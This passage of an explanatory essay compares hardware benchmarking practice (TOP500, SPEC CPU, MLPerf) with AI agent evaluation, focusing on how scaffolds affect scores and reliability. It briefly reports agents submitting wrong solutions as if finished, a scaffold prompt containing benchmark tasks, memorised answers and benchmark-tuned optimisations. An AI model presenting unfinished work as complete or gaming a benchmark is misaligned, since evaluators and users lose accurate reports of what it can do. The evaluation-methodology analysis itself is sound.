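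This has produced an unbroken 33-year series. The slowest computer on the first list performed 422 million operations a second. The slowest in November 2026 performed 2.857 quadrillion, nearly seven million times as many, according to 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. The series has also continued through changes in computer design. Five machines on the list exceed one exaflop. Four use accelerators such as GPUs, while LineShine has only general-purpose processors.

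A long series can still lose some of its relevance. HPL suits modern hardware unusually well because it does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. HPCG, a companion benchmark, does much less arithmetic per number. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, but with 22 petaflops, 1% of its HPL result. The November TOP500 list also had only 27 new machines, the fewest in its history, while companies were buying more computing equipment than ever. Much of that equipment goes into AI data centres that never appear on the list.

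### Strict and free entries

When testers may rewrite the software, the score depends on their skill as well as the machine. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded in 1988, handles this by defining two kinds of result. Its SPEC CPU benchmark consists of real programs, including a Python interpreter and a chess engine. Testers receive the source code, supply a computer and a compiler, and choose the compiler's settings, known as flags, which can make a program much faster.

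SPEC's run rules require testers to disclose a "base" result and let them choose whether to report a "peak" result. For base, the tester must compile all programs written in a given language with the same compiler and the same flags, in the same order. Base is meant to reflect what a customer who cares about speed but does not want to tune each program would get. Peak may use different flags for every program. It also allows feedback-directed optimisation, in which the tester compiles a program, runs it on practice data, and compiles it again using a record of which parts ran most often.

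MLPerf applies a similar split to AI hardware. MLCommons, an industry consortium with more than 125 members, publishes the benchmark, which measures how fast a machine trains or runs a given model, not how capable the model is. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entrants in the closed division all use the same model, while those in the open division may substitute or retrain it.

Entrants in MLPerf's closed division may rewrite the model's code for their own chips and store the model's numbers at lower precision, as long as accuracy barely drops. In the first MLPerf inference test, the reference version of ResNet-50, an image classification model, classified 76.46% of images correctly. Closed entries had to reach 99% of that figure, or 75.70%.

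| Type of entry | What the tester must keep | What the tester may change |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC base | Source code; one compiler and one set of flags per language within a suite | The choice of compiler and flags; a few approved flags that a program needs in order to run at all |
| SPEC peak | Source code | Flags for each program; feedback from practice runs; certain mathematical routines, which a tuned library may replace |
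| MLPerf closed | Model, data set and accuracy target | Hardware, code and number format; no retraining |
| MLPerf open | Task and data set | Model, training and accuracy target, with every departure from the closed rules documented |

Both organisations publish which rules each entrant followed. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares an open result with a closed one to state the differences. Strict rules cannot make companies run the same tests, however. In the April 2026 inference round, Nvidia, AMD and Intel submitted different configurations, models and scenarios, so their results were only partly comparable, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

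### SPEC CPU: a reference machine and a new suite every few years

SPEC has published seven generations of its processor benchmark, in 1989, 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006, 2017 and 2026. The first had 10 programs. According to SPEC (2026), the newest has 52 benchmarks based on 38 applications that the committee selected from more than 70 candidates, and some of the benchmarks need 64 GB of memory where their predecessors needed 16 GB.

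Each program's score is its running time on a reference machine divided by its running time on the machine under test. In an example from SPEC's overview of the 2026 suites, a program that plays the board game Othello took 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and 2,956 seconds on another machine, which therefore scored 12.70. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the nth root of the product of all n ratios.

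If a benchmark took an ordinary average of speeds relative to a reference machine, the winner would depend on which machine was the reference. Suppose machine A runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds, and machine B runs each in 20 seconds. Whichever of the two is the reference, the other averages 1.25 times its speed.

| Reference times | A's ratios | B's ratios | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
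|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s and 100 s | 10 and 2.5 | 5 and 5 | A wins, 6.25 to 5 | 5 each |
| 100 s and 400 s | 10 and 10 | 5 and 20 | B wins, 12.5 to 10 | 10 each |

With the geometric mean, the reference times cancel whenever someone compares two machines. If a₁ to aₙ are A's times and b₁ to bₙ are B's, then

score(A) / score(B) = ((b₁/a₁) × (b₂/a₂) × … × (bₙ/aₙ))^(1/n)

SPEC can therefore choose almost any computer as its reference. For 2026 it picked a Lenovo server with an Ampere eMAG processor, ending a long series of SPARC reference machines, as ServeTheHome notes.

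The cancellation works only within one generation of the benchmark. SPEC states that no formula converts 2017 scores to 2026 scores. Machines that did well on the old suites tend to do well on the new ones, but the correlation is "far from perfect" because the code, data and rules have changed. Even programs that appear in both generations have new workloads or newer source code. Under SPEC's fair-use rules, as reproduced in Oracle's *Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) CPU 2017 benchmark results License*, users should not compare results from different major releases.

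SPEC arranges an overlap between its old and new suites. It announced the new suites on 5 May 2026. Under its timetable, anyone submitting a 2017 result to its website from August onwards also had to submit 2026 results, and in November it stopped accepting 2017 results. Buyers can compare the paired scores from those three months to get a feel for the new scale, although SPEC does not turn them into an official conversion.

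The TOP500 has kept one problem and one series of results since 1993, even though few customers use their computers mainly to solve dense linear equations. SPEC instead starts a new series every 3 to 11 years so that its programs resemble the ones people run.

### Tests that compilers defeated

Some benchmarks stop being useful long before they look outdated. In 1984, Reinhold Weicker, an engineer at Siemens, published Dhrystone, a short artificial program that imitates the mix of operations in ordinary software. Manufacturers commonly divided a machine's result by 1,757, the number of times per second a VAX 11/780 minicomputer could run the program.

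Early versions of the Dhrystone benchmark calculated some values and never used them. A compiler may leave out any work that does not affect a program's output, so better compilers skipped part of the test. SPEC gives an extreme example in its list of common benchmarking mistakes. If a benchmark runs an empty loop a billion times, a compiler that deletes the loop looks a billion times faster than one that doesn't.

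Weicker's second version, in 1988, made such omissions harder, but Dhrystone also spends a large share of its time copying and comparing text strings of exactly 30 characters. A compiler that knows the length in advance can copy each string, with its end marker, in eight moves of four bytes instead of 31 moves of one byte. This optimization is legitimate, but it helps Dhrystone far more than it helps most real programs.

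The first SPEC suite had a similar weak spot. One of its ten programs, matrix300, multiplied 300 × 300 tables of numbers and spent about 99% of its time on a single line of code. John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* describes how an IBM compiler reorganised that calculation to reuse numbers while they were still in fast memory. The program ran nine times faster than with the previous compiler. Because the overall score was a geometric mean of ten results, this one gain multiplied it by 9^(1/10), an increase of about 25% on unchanged hardware. SPEC left matrix300 out of the 1992 suite.

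Today SPEC also bans "benchmark specials", optimisations that it considers too narrowly tuned to its tests. An optimisation counts as a special if, for example, the benchmark's name triggers it or the compiler contains pieces of the benchmark's code or output. It does not count as one if it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with the optimisation on and the median of ten with it off. If an optimisation meets both conditions, or neither, SPEC applies more subjective criteria.

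A ban on cheating would probably allow IBM's optimisation, since many scientific programs multiply large matrices. The problem was that the test depended on one line of code, which no ban would have fixed. SPEC therefore keeps the right to remove programs from a suite already in use and to republish old results under the revised metric.

### What carries over to AI benchmarks

These methods rely on processor benchmarks having a known correct output and measuring time. AI evaluations often have no known correct output and measure something other than time.

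**Leaving the method free** depends on a good check of the result. To check a LINPACK answer, a program multiplies A by the proposed solution and compares the result with b. For n unknowns, this takes about 2n² operations, or 3/n of the work of solving the equations. With a million unknowns, the check takes three millionths of the original work, and it exposes any seriously wrong answer. By contrast, a coding benchmark's hidden tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. Some tests, including many in SWE-bench Verified, also reject correct repairs.

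Terminal-Bench already lets agents choose much of their method, because it checks the files they produce and not the commands they use. AI evaluators still have to rule out some methods, such as finding the published fix online. LINPACK's adjustable problem size, n, is even harder to copy. An evaluator can't double the size of the Django username bug and keep the same kind of problem, so an AI benchmark can't grow with the systems it tests as HPL has.

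**Leaked answers** have no close parallel in hardware. SPEC sells its benchmark source code to anyone for $3,000, and engineers study it for years, but their machines still have to run the computation. A model that saw a bug fix in training may be able to reproduce it with hardly any work. The nearest hardware equivalent is a compiler with the benchmark's output stored inside it. The compiler's maker can find and disable that code, whereas a model's developer may not know that the model has memorised an answer and can't readily disable it.

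SPEC's test for specials would work better on scaffolds, because an evaluator can usually turn their components on and off. If a component raises the score on one benchmark but not on independent tasks of the same kind, it is probably too specialised for the higher score to be good evidence about the system. The threshold would have to be higher than 1.75%, or the number of runs much larger, because agentic scores vary widely from run to run.

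**Strict and free entries** carry over best to AI benchmarks, usually with a common scaffold for the strict comparison and native scaffolds for the free one. But a common scaffold is stricter than SPEC base, which lets each manufacturer use its own compiler and only forbids tuning it for each program. It also differs from MLPerf's closed division, which prescribes the model but lets entrants choose the surrounding software. An AI benchmark that followed SPEC base more closely would let each developer use one scaffold of its own, with the same prompts and settings for all tasks. Developers could then choose the tools their models use best.

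**A reference machine** has no exact equivalent in AI benchmarks. Halving the running time means the same thing for any program, but raising the share of tasks solved from 40% to 80% is not the same achievement on an easy benchmark as on a hard one. If the reference model never solves a task, its success rate is zero and a ratio to it is undefined. METR's time horizon comes closer because it uses human working times as the reference times. SPEC also needs to run its reference machine only once per suite, whereas a reference model used to detect changes in set-up would have to run again after each change. Open-weight models suit this better because an evaluator can keep them.

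A computer's speed, too, depends on the test used to measure it. LineShine scored about a hundred times higher on HPL than on HPCG. Engineers can trace most of that gap to the movement of data between memory and processor, but when two coding benchmarks rank the same models differently, the cause is often much harder to find.

**Regular replacement** is already normal in AI, on a shorter cycle than SPEC's. SPEC's 2017 suites lasted nine years, while OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified less than two years after publishing it. Hardware benchmarks that involve AI models have also had to change faster. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) reports that MLPerf's April 2026 inference round introduced five new models at once. MLCommons planned to accept results for a newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, at any time instead of twice a year, because important models now appear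 every few weeks (MLCommons, 2026).

Earlier versions of the benchmark ran the test program and the model server together as one local process. In MLPerf Endpoints, the test program sends requests to a web address, so it can measure any machine that answers through a standard interface. AI evaluators send requests to commercial models in the same way, but MLPerf's entrants also describe the hardware and software behind the address.

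**Removing bad tests** is easy to copy if the evaluator has kept the result of every task. Suppose a system solved 300 of 500 tasks, but 50 of the tasks turn out to be faulty, including 10 that it solved. The evaluator can correct its score from 60% to 64% (290 of 450) without running the system again. Deciding when to retire a whole benchmark takes more judgement.

SPEC's overlap rule may be the most useful precedent for an evaluator about to change a set-up. SPEC cannot offer a conversion between old and new scores because it replaces the programs, data and rules together. An AI evaluator who moves to a new scaffold or container can often keep the same tasks and models, and so has a better chance of finding out how the change affected the scores.

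## Choosing the scaffold for the claim being made

If a model scores 50% in one scaffold and 60% in another, both scores are correct. An evaluator should report the one that fits the claim being made.

A researcher who says that model A is better than model B usually wants this to hold for people who use other software. The scaffold should then favour neither model, so the usual solution is to run every model in a common scaffold. A buyer choosing between two products will run each model in one particular scaffold, often the developer's own (its native scaffold), so the evaluator should test exactly those systems. A safety team may want to know the most a model can do, for instance whether it could break into a network with the right software around it. This requires good elicitation, which is a serious effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. In practice, the evaluator tries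 several scaffolds and reports the best result.

The same runs can produce different winners. In this invented example, two developers have each built a scaffold for their own model, and a third party has built a neutral one:

| | Neutral scaffold | A's native scaffold | B's native scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 53% | 52% | 56% |

Model B leads by 3 points in the neutral scaffold. When the two are compared as products, A leads by 60% to 56%, and A also has the higher maximum. Gundlach and colleagues give similar advice to leaderboard designers. They recommend the scaffold that people will actually deploy if the aim is to predict ordinary use, and the best of several if the aim is to find the limit of what a system can do.

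The claim about models is the hardest to support, because a single common scaffold may happen to suit one of them.

### Why more tasks cannot replace more scaffolds

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed for educational tests, deals with a similar problem. A student's essay mark depends on the student, the question and the examiner. If one examiner marks everything and likes a certain student's style, setting more essays will not remove that student's advantage, so the school needs more examiners. In an agentic benchmark, the models are the students, the tasks are the questions and the scaffolds are the examiners.

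The best data for applying this theory come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a group at Princeton University. Unlike most leaderboards, HAL tests many models in more than one scaffold. Its first round covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 attempts and cost about $40,000 (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later version with 29,923 attempts, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model.

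They calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks models with this formula:

R = Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vₘₜ/t + Vₘₛ/s + Vₑ/(t × s))

Here t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. Vₘ is the variance between models after averaging over tasks and scaffolds, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. Vₘₜ measures how much models differ in the tasks that suit them, and Vₘₛ measures how much they differ in the scaffolds that suit them. Vₑ is the remaining variance, including chance. R runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the observed scores and the average scores the models would get across all tasks and scaffolds of the same kind.

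A scaffold that helps every model equally does not affect R, because it leaves the models' order unchanged. This holds only if every model runs in the same scaffolds.

Adding tasks shrinks every source of error except Vₘₛ/s. With unlimited tasks, the formula becomes

R = Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vₘₛ/s)

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the model variance is 1 and the model–scaffold variance is 0.5. With one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67. With four, the limit is 1/1.125, or 0.89. If the model–task variance is 1 and the remaining variance 3.29 (the value that Hardy and colleagues' method assumes), the results are as follows:

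| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 |
| Unlimited | 4 | Unlimited | 0.89 |

An evaluator with money for 200 runs per model does far better with 50 tasks in four scaffolds than with 200 tasks in one.

If the claim is about systems, the scaffold's contribution is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Two more variances matter here: Vₛ, the general differences between scaffolds, and Vₛₜ, the differences in which tasks suit them. The formula is

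R = (Vₘ + Vₛ + Vₘₛ) / (Vₘ + Vₛ + Vₘₛ + (Vₘₜ + Vₛₜ + Vₑ)/t)

All the error now shrinks as tasks are added. If Vₛ and Vₛₜ are both 1 in the invented example, 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.96. Using the same 50 tasks in one scaffold to rank models gave a reliability of 0.63.

Hardy and colleagues found the same contrast in the real data. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed systems but only 0.148 to 0.841 for models.

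| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks | Models tested | Model–scaffold pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 34 | 56 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 17 | 37 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 19 | 25 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 23 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 24 | 26 |
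| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 13 | 14 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 21 | 34 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 18 | 30 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 13 | 23 |

Giving a benchmark unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of its model ranking by at most 0.097. That largest gain would be on τ-bench Airline, which tests customer service. The gain on Online Mind2Web, where agents use live websites, would be 0.005.

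The figures for individual benchmarks are rough, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, which is hardly enough to estimate how models and scaffolds interact. One of the three τ-bench scaffolds in the later data is a "few-shot" agent. Kapoor and colleagues had dropped an agent of the same name from their own analysis after finding that its prompt contained tasks from the benchmark.

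Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If they are all nearly equal, Vₘ is small and even an excellent benchmark will rank them unreliably. Low reliability therefore doesn't mean that a benchmark tests something unimportant.

Even so, the main result follows from the design of most leaderboards. They run each model in only one or two scaffolds, so an evaluator can learn a lot about those systems but much less about the models inside them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that rankings stay stable when the scaffold changes. This agrees with the high reliabilities for systems, because the paper ranked complete systems. It tested whether a subset of tasks could predict the ranking on the full benchmark. For scaffolds the method had not seen, it predicted the order well but the scores much less well.

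### Comparisons with large effects

Some of the largest known gaps between scaffolds come from SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of Verified. HAL runs it in SWE-agent, a scaffold with special commands for reading and editing code, and in its own Generalist scaffold, where the model acts by writing Python. According to leaderboard figures that Zhang and colleagues quote, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the Generalist. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, and o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in the Generalist. With 50 tasks, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of roughly 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these gaps.

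In HAL's first round, the specialised scaffold did better than the Generalist in 11 of 12 comparisons on this benchmark and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. The Generalist was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues found that the better scaffold on Online Mind2Web depended on the model's developer. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, which controls a browser through software, and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots, so using either scaffold alone would have favoured one company's models.

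Native scaffolds account for two more large effects. Gundlach and colleagues call the performance of Claude models in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard exceptionally high. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models in the standard scaffold. Zhang and colleagues took these scores from Morph, which sells tools for coding agents and so has an interest in showing that tools matter.

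The most carefully documented large effect is in Starace (2026), *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web or reading files. Starace ran five models on 139 of these questions, three times each, in three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again
- a scaffold in which the model takes turns as planner, actor and rater
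- a scaffold in which the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with a planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points.

Two details of the experiment make this figure less impressive. The figure leaves out attempts affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as failures, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds is 14 points. ReAct also had a full web browser, while the other two scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor. Those two scaffolds improved on ReAct by almost the same amount for Opus, so the tools may explain much of its gap. The structure of the scaffold does seem to have mattered for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 75% with a planner, actor and rater and 86% with a plan written in advance, using the same tools both times.

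### Comparisons with small effects

People have often objected that METR's time horizons are too low because it uses plain scaffolds. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. In February 2026, it published a test of the objection, for which it also measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

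Neither native scaffold was significantly better. METR used the bootstrap, recalculating the comparison on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, very close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe is better but is not strong evidence. METR also raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million in case it had needed more, but the time horizon barely changed.

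METR's explanation is that Claude Code and Codex are designed for a person who checks in regularly, but METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, even though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev compared three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) with two models on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Token use differed much more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. Part of this gap may reflect how each scaffold counts tokens, but a buyer should still want to know about it.

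The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenCode more often ran out of time, and OpenHands-SDK sometimes submitted a wrong solution as if it were finished. A buyer who has to check an agent's work would care about these differences even if the success rates were identical.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, studied much longer work. Their 36 tasks in AI research and engineering gave agents 2 to 12 hours to improve a piece of software, and a program scored the result from 0 to 1. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Claude Code, in each model's native scaffold and in the open-source OpenCode. The three models ranked in the same order in every scaffold. When only the best of three runs on each task counted, no model's score changed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds. Averages over the three runs changed a little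 more, with Kimi scoring 0.055 higher in its native scaffold than in Claude Code, mainly because it had fewer bad runs.

### Why the results differ

| Comparison | Models | Scaffolds | Tasks | Effect of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL figures in Zhang and colleagues | 3 | A specialised coding scaffold and a generalist | 50, coding | 34 to 48 points |
| Starace | 5 | Three designs, one with different tools | 139, web search and files | Up to 28 points |
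| Vats and Golev | 2 | Three mature open-source scaffolds | 50, command line | 0 to 8 points |
| Li and colleagues | 3 | Native and open-source scaffolds | 36, research and engineering | Up to 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| METR | 2 | Native scaffolds and METR's own | METR's time-horizon tasks | No significant difference |

The quality of the scaffolds probably explains most of the contrast. The studies with small effects compared scaffolds that worked well for the tasks, while the largest gaps appeared when one scaffold was badly suited to them. Some poor results are due to bugs or contradictory instructions. AssistantBench's instructions are to return an empty answer if the information cannot be found, but one scaffold's instructions were to fill in an answer and mark it as false. Kapoor and colleagues report that models lost points when they tried to do both. On three of HAL's benchmarks,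 agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of the tasks they failed. In METR's own test, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them.

How much the scaffold matters also depends on the type of task. A shell works in much the same way in every scaffold, and on Li and colleagues' tasks the agents could measure their own progress. A website looks very different to an agent depending on whether the scaffold shows it a screenshot or the page's code. Within coding, Vats and Golev found little difference between scaffolds on most kinds of task, but OpenHands-SDK solved 69% of tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, against 38% for each of the other two scaffolds, though this comparison rests on only eight tasks.

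A large token budget can hide differences between scaffolds. If one scaffold needs 40 times as many tokens as another, they may both solve the same tasks with unlimited tokens, but a tight limit would stop the less efficient one early. Gundlach and colleagues saw signs that some scaffolds are more efficient at low budgets and others at high ones. An evaluator who reports that the scaffold made no difference should therefore state the budget.

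Small samples can make the gap between scaffolds look either small or large. The largest gap in Vats and Golev's study was 8 points, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 18, so the finding of a small effect partly reflects imprecision. Comparing the best and worst of several scaffolds tends to overstate the gap between them. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 5 points, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 8.5 points on average.

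Scaffolds can also change which tasks a model solves without changing how many it solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. Two scaffolds with equal scores are therefore not interchangeable, and an evaluator should keep the result for every task.

### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Stronger models might be expected to depend less on their scaffolds, and the declining gains on SWE-bench Verified seem to support this. Starace registered it as a prediction before his experiment. With the faulty attempts excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for the three Claude models was:

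| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (weakest) | 25 points | 26 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Opus 4.7 (strongest) | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on the easier questions and failed on the harder ones. The strongest model may have had little room to improve on the easier ones, as on SWE-bench Verified. In the item response model, a scaffold that adds 1 to a system's ability raises its chance of success from 50% to 73% on a task matched to its ability, but only from 95% to 98% on an easy one.

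The difference in tools also affects these figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had smaller gaps than Opus on the harder questions, but in Li and colleagues' study, the weaker Kimi gained more from a change of scaffold than GPT-5.5 did. These results do not show that sensitivity reliably falls as models improve. An evaluator should not drop the scaffold comparison just because a new model is stronger, especially if the tasks have also become harder.

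### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim, the Binding Constraint Thesis. In economics, a binding constraint is the limit that actually holds something back. They argue that on long tasks, scores among leading models of similar capability often vary at least as much with the scaffold as with the model. They conclude that leaderboards present gains from scaffolds as gains from models.

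Part of their case is a theoretical argument that recovering from mistakes over a long task is mainly the scaffold's job, because a model sees only what its scaffold shows it. This explains why a bad scaffold can make a good model perform badly. But it gives little evidence of how much the scaffolds in actual use differ, which the thesis depends on.

The test paired each of three models with each of three scaffolds and ran every combination twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved scaffold compressed the conversation and retried failed tool calls. The full scaffold did the same, but also checked every step and could return to an earlier state.

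| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance across scaffolds, averaged over the models, was 18.5, which was 7.8 times the variance across models, averaged over the scaffolds (2.4). The order of two models also reversed in six of the nine possible comparisons between scaffolds.

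The ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds are included. Zhang and colleagues picked models close together on a coding leaderboard and deliberately built very different scaffolds. If they had added a fourth model that scored 40% in every scaffold, the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to about 0.2. They would reply that their thesis covers only comparable models. But if "comparable" means having similar scores, the variance between models is almost automatically small. They acknowledge that they have no independent test of comparability and that scaffolds affect the leaderboard they used.

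The reversals are weaker evidence than they look. If the three models were exactly equal and chance alone decided their order in each scaffold, we would expect 4.5 reversals out of nine. Two of the leads in the table are only half a point. The models may simply be too close to rank, in which case the scaffold did not change a real order.

Zhang and colleagues say that an experiment would refute the thesis if results on long tasks varied more between comparable models than between scaffolds. Vats and Golev's published success rates suggest this pattern, with an average variance of 11 between models and about 8 between scaffolds, but 50 tasks are too few to settle the matter. Li and colleagues' stable ranking on tasks lasting hours is also hard to reconcile with the stronger form of the thesis.

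The larger data sets give mixed evidence on whether scores vary more with the model or the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in HAL scores than models did, after controlling for price and benchmark. Hardy and colleagues separated more sources of variation and found almost identical spreads for models and scaffolds, though the scaffold estimate was very uncertain. They put the probability that models vary more at about 50%.

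There is good evidence that scaffolds can matter as much as models when the models are close, but not for the stronger claim that scaffolds usually matter more. Zhang and colleagues' practical proposal does not depend on the stronger claim. They recommend reporting every score with a "harness card" that lists the scaffold's tools, memory, limits, retries, checks and permissions, and testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds.

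### Models trained in their own scaffolds

A model trained for months in its developer's own scaffold can come to rely on the exact names and behavior of the tools there, which a neutral scaffold would take away. But if each model runs in its native scaffold, the comparison also rewards good scaffold engineering. There may be no fully neutral test of such a model, just as no keyboard is neutral for comparing typists who learned different layouts.

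METR's comparison tested GPT-5 in Codex but not GPT-5-Codex, another OpenAI version of the model that might be much better at using that scaffold. METR doubted that switching to GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be large enough to change the order of many models.

The best way to detect a home advantage is to run each model in the other's scaffold. In the invented example at the start of this section, model A scores 10 points more in its own scaffold than in B's, and model B scores 4 points more in its own than in A's, so the average home advantage is 7 points. Averaged over both scaffolds, A scores 55% and B 54%, so 3 points of A's 4-point lead as a product come from its scaffold and how well the model and scaffold fit together.

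When a model scores lower in another developer's scaffold, also testing it in a neutral one helps show whether the cause is leaving its native scaffold or a poor fit with that particular replacement. A swap alone cannot separate the two. Li and colleagues used Claude Code as the common scaffold for their main comparison of seven models, which might have favoured Claude. Kimi scored 0.055 higher in its native scaffold than in Claude Code, but it also scored 0.046 higher in OpenCode, which belongs to neither model's developer. Most of the gain therefore came from leaving Claude Code, not from using the native scaffold. GPT-5.5 gained 0.019 in its native scaffold and 0.014 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first in all three settings.

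Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro with Claude Code, perhaps because Claude Code is a better scaffold for every model or because it suits Claude in particular. Running two or three other models in Claude Code on the same tasks would help show which.

How much a home advantage should count depends on the claim. It should count in full for a buyer who will use the native scaffold and in a test of the most a model can do, but not for a company that plans to put the model into its own software. That company should test the model in that software, or at least in scaffolds that none of the developers built.

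### A decision rule

An evaluator should write down the claim before choosing the scaffold, and then follow the matching row:

| Claim | Scaffolds to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| This system is better than that one | The exact version of each that people will use | Success rate, cost and types of failure for each system |
| This model is better than that one | Every model in at least two good scaffolds from different makers, preferably none of them native to a model in the comparison | The average, the score in each scaffold, and any change in the order |
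| This is the most the model can do | Several, including the native one, with a generous budget | The best result, as a lower limit on what the model can do |

For a claim about models, the number of scaffolds depends on how strongly the models and scaffolds interact. Rearranging the formula for unlimited tasks gives the minimum for a chosen reliability R:

s ≥ (R / (1 − R)) × (Vₘₛ / Vₘ)

In the invented case, where the ratio of the variances is 0.5, a reliability of 0.8 requires two scaffolds and 0.9 requires five. A small trial with several models in two scaffolds gives a first estimate of the ratio. Hardy and colleagues also report that agreement between two scaffolds on the order of models ranges from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. For a reliability of 0.8, one scaffold is enough when agreement is 0.85, but the evaluator would need about 20 when it is 0.15, although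 that estimate is so uncertain that three might be enough. When the number of scaffolds needed is impractically large, the evaluator should drop the claim about models and report results for systems instead.

Running fewer tasks in each scaffold can make room for more scaffolds within the same number of runs. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier systems had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranked systems well. The method needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode had only four. In the invented example, going from 100 tasks in one scaffold to 50 tasks in each of two keeps the number of runs the same and raises reliability from 0.65 to 0.77.

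If the claim is about agentic work in general, spreading the tasks over several benchmarks also helps. Hardy and colleagues project that the same number of tasks would give a reliability of about 0.44 on one benchmark and 0.75 across nine.

Reporting the best score from several scaffolds tends to overstate performance. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. The evaluator should therefore choose the scaffold on practice tasks and report its score on the remaining tasks, as METR does. This matters even more if someone has tuned a scaffold to the benchmark. When Li and colleagues let a model improve a scaffold using three tasks, average scores rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same kind, with no clear improvement on unrelated tasks.

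An evaluator who can test models in only one scaffold can still publish a useful comparison by naming the scaffold in the claim, as in "model A scored higher than model B in mini-SWE-agent". If a second scaffold reverses the order by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should report both results and leave the models unranked.

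## Specifying hardware, limits and access to the model

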